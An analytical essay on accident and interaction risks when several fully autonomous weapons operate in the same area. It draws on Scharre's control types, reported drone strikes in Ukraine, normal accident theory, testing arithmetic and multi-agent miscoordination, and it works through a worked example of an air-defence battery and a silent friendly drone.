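# Accident risk when fully autonomous weapons operate in the same area

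## What fully autonomous weapons are and how they come to share a battlefield

A fully autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets while nobody can supervise it and intervene in time. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for years about whether armies may use such weapons. A narrower debate about safety is about how often these weapons will hit something their users did not mean to hit, and how much damage they will do before anyone stops them.

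Both questions get harder when several such weapons operate in the same area. Software that can handle a real battlefield is complex, and nobody can test every state it might enter. Two weapons can also follow their instructions exactly and still collide, shoot at each other or ruin each other's missions. The result is an interaction accident, which is harm that arises from how systems affect each other, even if none of them is broken. Few fully autonomous weapons have been used in combat, so the evidence on these risks comes mostly from related systems, such as missile batteries with human crews, simulated software agents and financial trading programs.

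### Who can stop the weapon

These weapons are usually sorted by what the operator can still do after switching them on. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) distinguishes three types of control. Destroying an air-defence radar is a good example, because militaries already own weapons of more than one type that do it.

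In semi-autonomous operation, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. Scharre's example is HARM, an American missile that homes in on a radar's emissions. The aircrew decides which radar to attack and the missile finds its way there. A supervised autonomous weapon would also search for targets. Scharre's comparison doesn't include a supervised radar hunter, but one could be a drone that patrols an area, detects a radar and begins its attack while an operator watches on a screen and can call it off. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, is fully autonomous. It loiters over a wide area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar. The people who launch a Harpy choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar, which they may not know exists.

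The types differ in how much time passes between a mistake and its correction. If a HARM attacks the wrong emitter, the crew has lost one missile and can hold back the next. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it or it stops. A Harpy destroys itself in its only attack, so its damage potential is the harm one warhead can do. A reusable drone with the same sensor and targeting software but a full load of missiles could repeat the error until it ran out of ammunition.

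The words "in time" in the definition matter. Scharre compares a supervisor who is slower than the machine to an inattentive passenger who can grab the steering wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic but has only the illusion of control. A machine can also move between categories. A household thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is out, but supervised if the owner is watching and adjusting it from a phone. By the same reasoning, a supervised weapon becomes fully autonomous when the enemy jams its data link, unless it has instructions to stop.

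A weapon does not have to be complex or intelligent to be fully autonomous. A land mine has a simple mechanism, but it is fully autonomous by the definition above because it explodes when something presses on it, with nobody watching. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines of code, but a pilot decides what it shoots at. Scharre points out that a machine's complexity is independent of how it is controlled. He treats intelligence as a separate property and reserves the word for machines that do what would take a person real thought, even if only on a narrow problem, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Some of the disagreement about whether autonomous weapons exist is about what these words mean. Scharre wrote in 2016 that they generally did not exist, but he listed the Harpy as one in the same paper.

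Separating the type of control from complexity is useful because they create different dangers. The type of control affects how much harm a weapon can do before anyone corrects it, while complexity affects how well its users can predict what it will do. A mine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, but it is simple enough that the people who lay it know how it will behave. More complex software can handle more situations, which improves safety, but it also makes even trained operators less sure of its limits.

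American military policy calls the kind of accident that could result an unintended engagement. Scharre quotes the Defense Department's definition, which covers any use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including more collateral damage than the law of war or the commander's intent allows. Fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake, is one kind. Because the definition depends on what people intended, an unintended engagement can happen without any malfunction. For example, if a Harpy's launch crew expects only enemy radars in an area and an ally switches on a radar that matches the target description, the Harpy can work perfectly and still cause fratricide. An attack on an enemy is also an unintended engagement if the commander had meant to leave that enemy alone.

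### What armies had used by late 2026

A person still chooses the target for most attack drones in the war in Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile news site's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that both sides use machine vision on a large scale only for the last stretch of an attack, when the drone locks on to something the operator has already picked. That makes these drones semi-autonomous. One reason to make them more autonomous is jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, but a fibre-optic cable also solves this problem because there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

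The earlier of two notable attacks reportedly took place around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. It became public when New Scientist published the story on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's notice about the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones in a setting called "Terminator mode" cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware.

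Humans chose only the area and whether to launch, and the drones were to destroy anything within that area. This suggests that the safety of a Ukrainian patrol, or of another Ukrainian drone on the ground, would have depended entirely on somebody keeping it out of the area.

The Bakhmut attack is plausible but unproven, because the evidence comes down to one man, who makes drones for a living. Nobody appears to have watched the strike live. According to Tom's Hardware, human pilots later flew other drones over the area, and the Ukrainians concluded from this that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". By November, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) was describing the dead as "at least two combatants", which is a little firmer than the original claim. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that it does not field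 weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. That position is weak evidence against a test, since testing a weapon is different from fielding it. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine's forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

The second attack is much better documented. On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and investigators who examined wreckage from this and other strikes concluded that the drone had flown without any link to an operator. It had a camera but no antenna, and it was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May.

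The strongest evidence for the claim is the drone's code. The computer's memory was unencrypted, and the Ukrainian experts say the code showed which kinds of object the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack. Radio silence is weaker evidence, because a drone piloted through a fibre-optic cable is radio-silent too, although investigators would presumably have noticed the cable. The investigators also found images of the terrain in the drone's computer, but stored images only show how a drone finds its way. The American Tomahawk cruise missile was already comparing camera pictures with stored ones in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons").

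Outsiders have checked the hardware. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), New York Times reporters photographed the computers inside two of the recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. But the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the analysis of the code comes from one side in the war. The many other news reports add no independent support because they retell the same investigation, though the headline of the Norwegian site Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) does attribute the claim to Ukraine, ending with "Ukraine believes".

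People also decided more in this case than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. By the Ukrainian account, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and then pick out a final target itself, probably a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which is right but incomplete, because they also selected the site. The drone was fully autonomous if the target was an individual tank, but if the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the drone was a semi-autonomous weapon that only refined its aim. It is also unclear whether the targeting software contributed to the deaths, since the drone failed to get around a building on its approach, and a drone with a human pilot can also crash that way.

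The case that clearly fits the definition rests on a single witness. The other case has better evidence, but people made more of the choices in it. Neither was clearly the first of its kind. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though it was unclear whether they had killed anyone, according to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021). Mines have been killing people without a human decision for much longer.

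More weapons that need little or no human control are being developed. Molfar and AIN describe Russian work on jet-powered drones and cruise missiles that would find and attack targets on their own, and cite Ukrainian intelligence reports that some weapons with this ability have already appeared. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, although it relied on a map that people had drawn. A June 2026 brief in Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that will need a human only at the last step.

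Journalists tend to call any such group a swarm. In the stricter sense, the members of a swarm coordinate their actions, as ants or bees do, but the drones in both attacks seem to have acted independently. The ten near Bakhmut had cut their communications link. The six over Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing, so they could not have coordinated by radio which tank each would attack.

### Four ways in which weapons meet

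The danger when fully autonomous weapons share an area depends partly on who could have known, before launch, what rules each would follow. Someone who knows both weapons' rules can arrange deconfliction, which means keeping friendly systems apart or setting rules between them so that they don't interfere with or attack each other.

The easiest case is a meeting between identical weapons of one force, which is probably what happened in both Ukrainian attacks. Both weapons run the same software, which the force's engineers can read. The engineers may still fail to foresee what a group will do, since many simple machines together can behave in ways that none of them does alone. Scharre warns that if one of a set of identical weapons is vulnerable to hacking or some other failure, the rest probably are too, so a military has to consider the damage that all of them could do at once.

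The risk of accidents increases when one force uses different weapons under separate commands. For example, an air force might send radar-hunting weapons over a valley on the same afternoon that an army brigade launches drones programmed to destroy anything in it. The military has all the relevant knowledge, but it is split between two headquarters, and possibly two manufacturers, so somebody has to put it together beforehand. That knowledge also goes out of date. According to Small Wars Journal, a software update or new sensor can greatly expand what a weapon can do within a week, while military institutions are used to writing rules for hardware that stays the same.

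Allies can tell each other their weapons' rules, but often they won't want to share all of them. Governments tend to classify targeting software, and the companies that write it guard their commercial secrets. Small Wars Journal predicts friction in coalition operations unless the United States and its allies agree on common definitions and standards. My guess is that allies will share when and where their weapons will operate more readily than they share code. That is enough to keep the weapons apart, but it doesn't help much to predict what they will do if they meet anyway.

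Enemies cannot count on knowing the rules that each other's weapons follow, and each side has good reason to hide its own. An opponent who learns how a weapon reacts can provoke that reaction on purpose, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". Each side learns about the other's weapons by watching them and examining wreckage. The Ukrainian experts learned part of the rules for Russian drones by reading the target categories in an unencrypted module, but only after the drones had arrived.

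People disagree about how worried to be about these encounters, and their views fall roughly into four positions, some of which are compatible. One, which draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, is that systems this complex and fast will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their makers are. Another is that weapons can defeat each other's objectives even when they all work as designed, because goals that make sense separately may be impossible to meet in the same place at the same time. A third is that the worst danger lies between enemies, whose weapons could react to each other and escalate a conflict before any leader has decided to. The fourth, in contrast to the other three, is that militaries can keep the risk acceptable, as they do with other dangerous weapons, by testing autonomous weapons thoroughly, limiting where and when they operate,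 and keeping people able to intervene where possible.

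## The view that complexity makes accidents unavoidable

Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A normal accident, in his sense, is rare, but people should expect one eventually because the way the system's parts fit together makes it possible. Two publications from 2016 apply the theory to autonomous weapons: the paper in which Scharre sets out his types of control, and *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute in Geneva. Both argue that good design and testing can make accidents with these weapons rarer but cannot rule them out. No accident with a fully autonomous weapon was available to study, so their cases come from power plants, spacecraft, airliners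 and weapons with human crews. The argument therefore depends on how closely a fully autonomous weapon resembles those systems.

### Complex interaction and tight coupling

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow starts from the fact that every part of a system can fail, including the procedures and the people. Engineers therefore add alarms, backups and buffers, which usually work. But occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators.

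Failures combine unexpectedly more easily in systems with complex interactions, where parts affect each other outside the normal order of work. An assembly line has few such interactions, so a breakdown in the middle won't combine unexpectedly with another near the end. A chemical plant has more, for example because it uses waste heat from one stage to warm another.

Whether a surprise turns into a disaster depends on how tightly the system's parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can respond. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, so when it gives way, nobody can stop the water, but the failure is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill or a dean makes a bad decision, there is time to find a substitute or change course. Perrow expects normal accidents only in systems that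 are both complex and tightly coupled, and he includes weapon systems among them.

At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their pipes closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. According to Scharre, the operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. Over half the core melted. Perrow counts four failures and writes that the staff could easily have handled any one alone.

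By these criteria, a land mine is like the dam because its mechanism is simple. A drone that navigates by camera, classifies vehicles and decides when to fire is closer to the power plant. It is also tightly coupled internally, because a wrong classification leads directly to a shot.

Coupling between weapons varies much more. The ten drones that reportedly attacked near Bakhmut had cut their communications, so they could not pass errors to each other by radio. Drones that share a list of targets could spread an error. So could drones that treat incoming fire as proof of an enemy, since one mistaken shot might start an exchange of fire between friendly machines.

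### Where the surprises come from

The most ordinary source of surprise is programming error. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has cut to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. Even at the lower rate, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of the F-35's, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, and few would involve targeting. NASA eliminated the errors in the Space Shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre considers the same painstaking process unfeasible for programs of many millions. The software for a weapon that only has to recognise a radar signal might be small enough for this process, but the software for one that has to tell a tank from a tractor in a village probably would not be.

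Errors can also go unnoticed in combinations of parts that each work. Engineers test software by putting it into various states and watching what it does. A state is a particular set of values for everything the machine is sensing, remembering and doing. In a 2015 report that Scharre quotes, the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist warned that autonomous software has "too many possible states and combination of states" for anyone to test them all.

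Neural networks add another difficulty because they learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so there is no line of code to inspect when one goes wrong. Scharre describes a study of image classifiers that were about as good as people at naming ordinary objects, but that also identified patterns of static and wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. No person would make these mistakes, so a soldier cannot guess what other mistakes the classifiers might make. UNIDIR adds that nobody could formally prove how such a network would behave, and that the methods for examining what it had learned were crude. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2016, but a lower average error rate doesn't show where the remaining errors are.

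Maas (2018) also points out in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that operators of an opaque system may not know what a near miss looks like, so they may get few warnings before a serious failure.

Some failures appear only in a new environment. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. The designers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there. UNIDIR gives the example of a weapon that has learned to operate where it may attack any unidentified moving vehicle, and then encounters an ambulance or a bus full of civilians. Developers of driverless cars can look for such cases on real roads. Google's cars had covered more than two million kilometres by 2016, and the company still wanted considerably more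 testing. Weapons developers cannot get comparable experience of combat in peacetime. When several weapons share an area, each is part of the others' environment, so a drone that passed its tests alone may never have encountered the smoke, debris and radio noise that the others produce.

A battlefield also contains people who want the machine to fail, which a power plant normally does not. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a software agent against deliberately hostile disturbances instead of random ones. The hostile disturbances exposed failures that random ones would almost never have produced. An enemy can search for weaknesses in the same way, and then repeatedly trigger a failure that was one in a million in testing.

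UNIDIR notes that a commander would presumably not want friendly autonomous weapons to act too predictably if this helped the enemy counter them. But nearby friendly units need the weapons to be predictable so that they can stay out of the way.

### Pairs, states and encounters

The number of ways weapons can affect each other grows faster than the number of weapons. A group of n weapons contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the two weapons in any pair could collide or misidentify each other as enemies. Ten weapons form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

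The number of joint states grows even faster. If each weapon can be in k states, n weapons have k^n joint states. Ten weapons with 100 states each have 100^10, or 10^20, joint states, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three million years to test them all.

These figures are upper limits, and how close a real force comes to them depends on coupling, or how much the weapons can affect each other. If the ten weapons cannot affect each other, as with drones in different valleys, engineers can test each one separately, which takes 1,000 tests (10 × 100). Engineers can also sometimes show that a whole class of states is harmless without testing each one. The arithmetic is therefore a good argument against relying on brute-force testing in a crowded area, but a weaker one against operating several autonomous weapons in the same war.

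The risk of an accident depends on the number of encounters as well as on complexity. Suppose a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking a friendly aircraft each time it encounters one, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of at least one such attack in N encounters is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance in each. Over two million encounters, this chance is about 86%, and the average number of attacks is two.

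Two million encounters is a plausible number. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, estimated that American Patriot missile batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft in that campaign. Scharre uses the two million figure to show how a reassuring test result can mislead. Policymakers might well approve a weapon that is 99.99% safe in any one encounter, but a one-in-10,000 chance of fratricide would lead to about 200 fratricides over two million encounters.

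The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful, however. Identical weapons run the same code, fly in the same weather and face the same enemy, so their failures are likely to come in clusters. For the same average number of failures, clustering makes a campaign less likely to have any accident, but any accident that does happen will be much worse.

### How much damage a failure can do

Damage potential, as Scharre uses the term, depends partly on how hazardous the task is, since a weapon with 2,000-pound bombs can do more harm than one with a taser. It also depends on how long the fault lasts before someone corrects it, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. If a weapon keeps attacking the wrong things, the number of attacks is limited by the smallest of its ammunition supply, its firing rate multiplied by the time to correction, and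 the number of mistaken targets within its reach.

In an invented example of how the limits work, a drone carries four missiles, can fire one every ten minutes and is out of contact for three hours. A software flaw makes it mistake friendly radars for enemy ones in heavy rain. It has time for 18 attacks but only enough missiles for four. If a supervisor could stop it within 15 minutes of the first shot, it would make at most two attacks.

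Suppose that fifty of these drones are in the air with the same software, and that the rain covers the whole front. All fifty fail together, and they can make 200 wrong attacks if there are that many friendly radars within reach. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many systems fail at once. It doesn't require any coupling between the drones, which could be hundreds of kilometres apart and never exchange a signal.

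Suppose also that it rains this heavily on one mission in a hundred. The fleet then averages two wrong attacks per mission. Fifty drones with unrelated flaws, each with a 1% chance of failing on a mission, would also average two. At least one of them would fail on about 40% of missions, usually causing no more than four wrong attacks. The fleet with the shared flaw would make no wrong attacks on 99% of missions and 200 on each of the rest. A force that flew thirty test missions would almost certainly discover that the drones with unrelated flaws were unreliable, but it would probably see no failures from the fleet with the shared flaw and approve it.

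Scharre illustrates common-mode failure with the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant had protection against earthquakes, floods and loss of power, but in 2011 one earthquake cut off grid power and sent a wave over the flood walls that disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. He argues that soldiers make plenty of mistakes but that, unlike identical machines, thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. That is true up to a point, but soldiers also share training and habits, including the habit of trusting a machine's output.

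Maas suggests using varied designs so that one flaw cannot disable everything. This would help against such common-mode failures, but engineers would have to consider more kinds of encounters. Fifty identical drones can form only one kind of pair, while drones of five designs can form 15, counting pairs of the same design.

Scharre compares the HARM, the Harpy and two hypothetical drones to show how the type of control contributes to accident risk. He supposes that all four share targeting software that mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM flies for only about four and a half minutes and sees a limited area, so it could hit the wrong object only if that object were close to where the crew aimed. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long, so it is more likely to find something it should not attack. The crew may also be unable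 to recall Harpies already in the air.

Both drones could fire several missiles and return to base. The semi-autonomous one would search as wide an area as a Harpy, but would send its target data to a controller and wait for approval before each shot. If a missile went astray, the controller could refuse to approve the next shot. Nobody could stop the fully autonomous drone from firing again, and depending on its design, it could fly for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles.

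Because the software is the same in all four, the comparison isolates the effect of control and ammunition, and it supports his claim that autonomy raises damage potential, other things being equal. In war, other things often differ. If jamming has cut the link, the semi-autonomous drone may be useless, and the commander's alternative to the autonomous one may be to fire a volley of missiles at suspected positions or send a pilot to look. Scharre accepts that militaries should also count the risk of going without a weapon. Designers can also choose how much damage a weapon is able to do, so an autonomous drone with one small warhead and an hour's fuel can do less harm by mistake than a bomber with a crew.

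### What "inevitable" leaves out

Any event with a fixed chance above zero will almost certainly happen given enough time, whether the system is simple or complex. If the chance of fratricide per encounter were one in a billion instead of one in a million, two million encounters would produce an accident with a probability of only about 0.2%. Normal accident theory helps identify which systems to worry about, but it doesn't provide either number or predict whether an accident will happen next month or long after the weapon is retired. In a remark that Williams and Yampolskiy quote, Samir Shrivastava and his co-authors wrote that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", because some systems will be retired before they have an accident.

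Complexity and coupling also don't produce accidents by themselves, an objection raised in *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a discussion of the theory with an example from aviation. Something like a leaking seal or a rainstorm has to start the accident, and how often that happens is a separate question.

Scharre concedes that designers often cannot predict the rate of such accidents. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger that NASA staff put the chance of losing a shuttle at anywhere from about one in 100 to one in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

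Testing cannot easily settle such disputes when the chance of failure is small. To be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than once in a million encounters, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the war in which the weapon is eventually used. Simulation can provide that many trials, but only of situations that its designers thought to include.

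If the rate is unknown, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no record of safe operation, however long, rules out a future normal accident. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too vague to determine which ones, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects.

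Some of the cases in the two 2016 publications support Hopkins's first two complaints. Scharre discusses the Challenger disaster as a normal accident, and UNIDIR cites both Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor explosion to show that complex systems fail despite careful planning. But Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that neither was truly a system accident, his other name for a normal accident, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes that they could clearly have avoided. He also thinks that ordinary failures of single components, which people can prevent, are far more common than normal accidents. By his own theory, most accidents with autonomous weapons would probably be avoidable.

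Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think that Perrow identified the right dangers but was too pessimistic in his conclusion. In their view, he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, in which extra parts take over or give protection when others fail. They agree with him that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling between parts. Perrow himself notes that the jet engine is simpler than the piston engine, and that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate lanes.

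More capable software could raise or lower the risk, and complexity alone doesn't show whether a particular upgrade prevents more accidents than it causes. A drone that recognises ambulances will avoid some attacks that a cruder one would make. But Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault that appeared in the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers introduced industrial controllers that adjusted themselves to the process they were running. During long quiet periods, a controller received too little varied data to keep its settings accurate, and they drifted. After working well for a long time, it would suddenly begin to oscillate, and the oscillation supplied the data it needed to settle down. Simpler controllers had never had this fault, and an operator who didn't know about it would have found it incomprehensible.

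According to Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, Perrow replied to them that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been running, and that normal accidents are inevitable even in organisations that follow the best safety practices. The claim about inevitability mostly restates his theory. The point about running time is more useful, because it means that years without an accident are no evidence that anyone has removed the conditions for one. This matters especially for weapons whose software changes every few weeks, since each update can introduce interactions that the earlier record doesn't cover.

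A stronger defence is that Perrow's policy advice doesn't need an exact accident rate. He proposes that societies abandon, scale back or redesign any complex, tightly coupled system that could kill hundreds of people in one accident. Scharre applies the same reasoning to weapons through his idea of damage potential. A commander who cannot know the chance that fifty drones will fail together can still decide not to launch fifty with the same software, or can arm each with one missile instead of four. This is good advice, but it supports limits on autonomous weapons better than it supports the claim that a serious accident is bound to happen.

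Perrow also acknowledges that catastrophes are rarer than the failures that could cause them. After the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because a disaster also requires other conditions, such as wind blowing in the wrong direction and many people living nearby. Such luck is less likely with an autonomous weapon, because it searches for targets. Williams and Yampolskiy similarly write that a machine that kills when it works correctly is much more dangerous in an accident than one that harms people only when it malfunctions.

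The defenders can reply that armies may not choose simpler designs. Dulac and colleagues themselves say that people build complex, tightly coupled systems because they are often more capable and efficient. Maas thinks that AI is safer where decisions take effect slowly, or where everyone involved wants the system to work safely, and that neither condition holds on a battlefield. UNIDIR gives the example of a commander who keeps radio silence to preserve surprise, although this prevents the operator from shutting down a weapon that has begun to misbehave. Armies also have strong reasons to avoid killing their own soldiers, which favours safer designs. Even so, this version of the argument is more convincing than the mathematical one. If it is right, serious accidents are likely because of what armies want from their weapons, but it remains unclear how many a more cautious army could prevent.

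The accidents Perrow describes also all begin with something failing, even if it is only a seal. Dulac and colleagues point out that parts working properly can cause accidents too, if they interact in unsafe ways. Two weapons with no software errors could still have an accident of this kind.

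## The view that weapons working as designed can defeat each other's objectives

Reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability, in engineering, is the probability that a machine does what its specification requires, over a given time and in given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably while releasing poison into the surrounding area. She concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

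Higher reliability can make an accident between two weapons more likely. Suppose an air-defence battery is programmed to shoot down every aircraft that does not identify itself, and a friendly drone is programmed not to transmit on its way to a target. If the battery never misses, it will destroy the drone unless at least one of the two malfunctions. When each works as programmed 90% of the time, independently of the other, the battery will destroy the drone in 81% of their encounters (0.9 × 0.9). If better engineering raises the reliability of each to 99.9%, that share rises to 99.8%.

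A single designer would probably notice such a clash. Leveson mentions automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must also open anywhere in an emergency. Whoever writes the door software has both requirements and must reconcile them. The requirements for the battery and the drone, however, may be held by two different manufacturers, and each set makes sense by itself.

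Leveson also argues that decisions can each be correct in their own context and still combine into a disaster. Her example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The people who designed the harbour, planned the timetable and managed the cargo did not see how their decisions affected each other. The case also includes an ordinary failure, because the crewman who should have closed the bow doors was asleep in his cabin.

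### Shared, overlapping and opposed goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures between AI systems by how far the systems' goals agree. Most of its examples are civilian, but the classification also works for weapons.

Miscoordination occurs when systems with the same goal fail to act in compatible ways. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe rules, but cars following different rules on the same road can collide. Systems have the same goal in this strict sense only if they rank all outcomes identically. Two drones share a goal if both score a point whenever either hits a tank, but not if only the drone that hits it scores, because each can then gain at the other's expense.

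Systems whose goals differ but overlap can end up in conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define as any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier. In such an outcome, at least one party could do better without any other doing worse. This broad definition covers wars, lawsuits, and overfishing that leaves every fleet with less to catch.

If two sides' goals are completely opposed, whatever one side gains the other loses. Hammond and colleagues leave these cases out because no outcome is better for both sides than another, so there is no cooperation that could fail. They also discuss collusion, or unwanted cooperation, which is mainly a problem in markets.

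Two weapons of the same force can conflict even when their commander has a single aim, because a weapon's software usually contains only part of what its commander wants. For example, one weapon may be programmed to protect a base and another to destroy a bridge, with neither program assigning any value to the other weapon's task. If engineers gave both weapons exactly the same goal, all their failures would be miscoordination, as when two radar-hunting drones dive into the same radar and leave another one working.

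Two allied governments start with different goals. Both want to win, but each is likely to care most about its own troops and territory, and each has its own legal limits. One ally's drones may be doing exactly what their owner wanted even when they drive an enemy column towards a sector where the other ally has few troops.

Enemies have opposed goals over any particular tank, and it is not an accident when a drone destroys the tank it was sent to destroy. But enemies usually share some goals too, such as keeping a border skirmish from becoming a war, so their weapons can also be in conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

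Few lists of AI risks include these problems. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 documents that classify AI risks and found that only 7% of the frameworks included risks from several systems interacting. This figure shows that the subject gets little attention, but it doesn't measure how dangerous these interactions are.

### A battery and a silent drone

The encounter between the battery and the drone is a case of miscoordination if both design teams want what is best for the force. Suppose both weapons are fully autonomous. The battery can fire on anything unidentified, or only on aircraft it recognises as enemy. The drone can stay silent throughout, or answer coded queries from friendly identification equipment (IFF) until it has passed the battery. The invented numbers below are the total value to the force of what both weapons achieve.

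| | Battery fires on anything unidentified | Battery fires only on recognised enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Drone keeps silent | 4 | 16 |
| Drone answers friendly queries | 18 | 14 |

The strict firing rule protects the base fully, which is worth 10. The cautious rule lets some enemy drones through and is worth 6. A strike by a silent drone is worth 10, and a strike by a drone that answers queries is worth 8, because the enemy may detect the replies and get some warning. If the battery shoots the drone down, the force gets no strike and loses an aircraft. That counts as −6, which reduces the 10 for protecting the base to a total of 4.

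If each team considers only its own weapon, the battery team will choose the strict rule, because 10 is better than 6, and the drone team will choose silence, because 10 is better than 8. Together, these choices produce the worst result in the table, although neither team has made a mistake about its own weapon.

If the drone's designers know that the battery fires on anything unidentified, they will compare 4 for silence with 18 for answering and make the drone answer. This saves the drone but gives up two points' worth of secrecy, and nobody has to change the battery. If the designers instead think there is a probability q that the battery follows the strict rule, silence is worth 16 − 12q on average and answering is worth 14 + 4q, so answering is better whenever q is above one in eight. They would choose silence only if they were very confident that the battery would hold its fire, or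 if they had never thought about the battery.

Their knowledge also has to be up to date. If the battery's commander adopts the strict rule after a fully autonomous drone has left, the drone may have no communications link for receiving the update.

A silent drone and a cautious battery would also work, with a total of 16. As with driving on the left or the right, the danger comes from mixing the two arrangements. But commanders have reasons to dislike the cautious rule. In January 2024 an enemy drone killed American troops at the Tower 22 base in Jordan. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base, according to *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024).

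People have also made the opposite mistake, with weapons they controlled themselves. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, which had just joined a European Union mission in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone. Both missed. According to *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024), the drone was reportedly flying with its transponder off, and the Germans fired only after asking nearby allies about it. Two years later the American military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas. A joint statement by the agencies involved, quoted in *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026), called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. Neither report explains why nobody identified the drone in time, but in both cases the weapon and the drone belonged to separate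 organisations on the same side.

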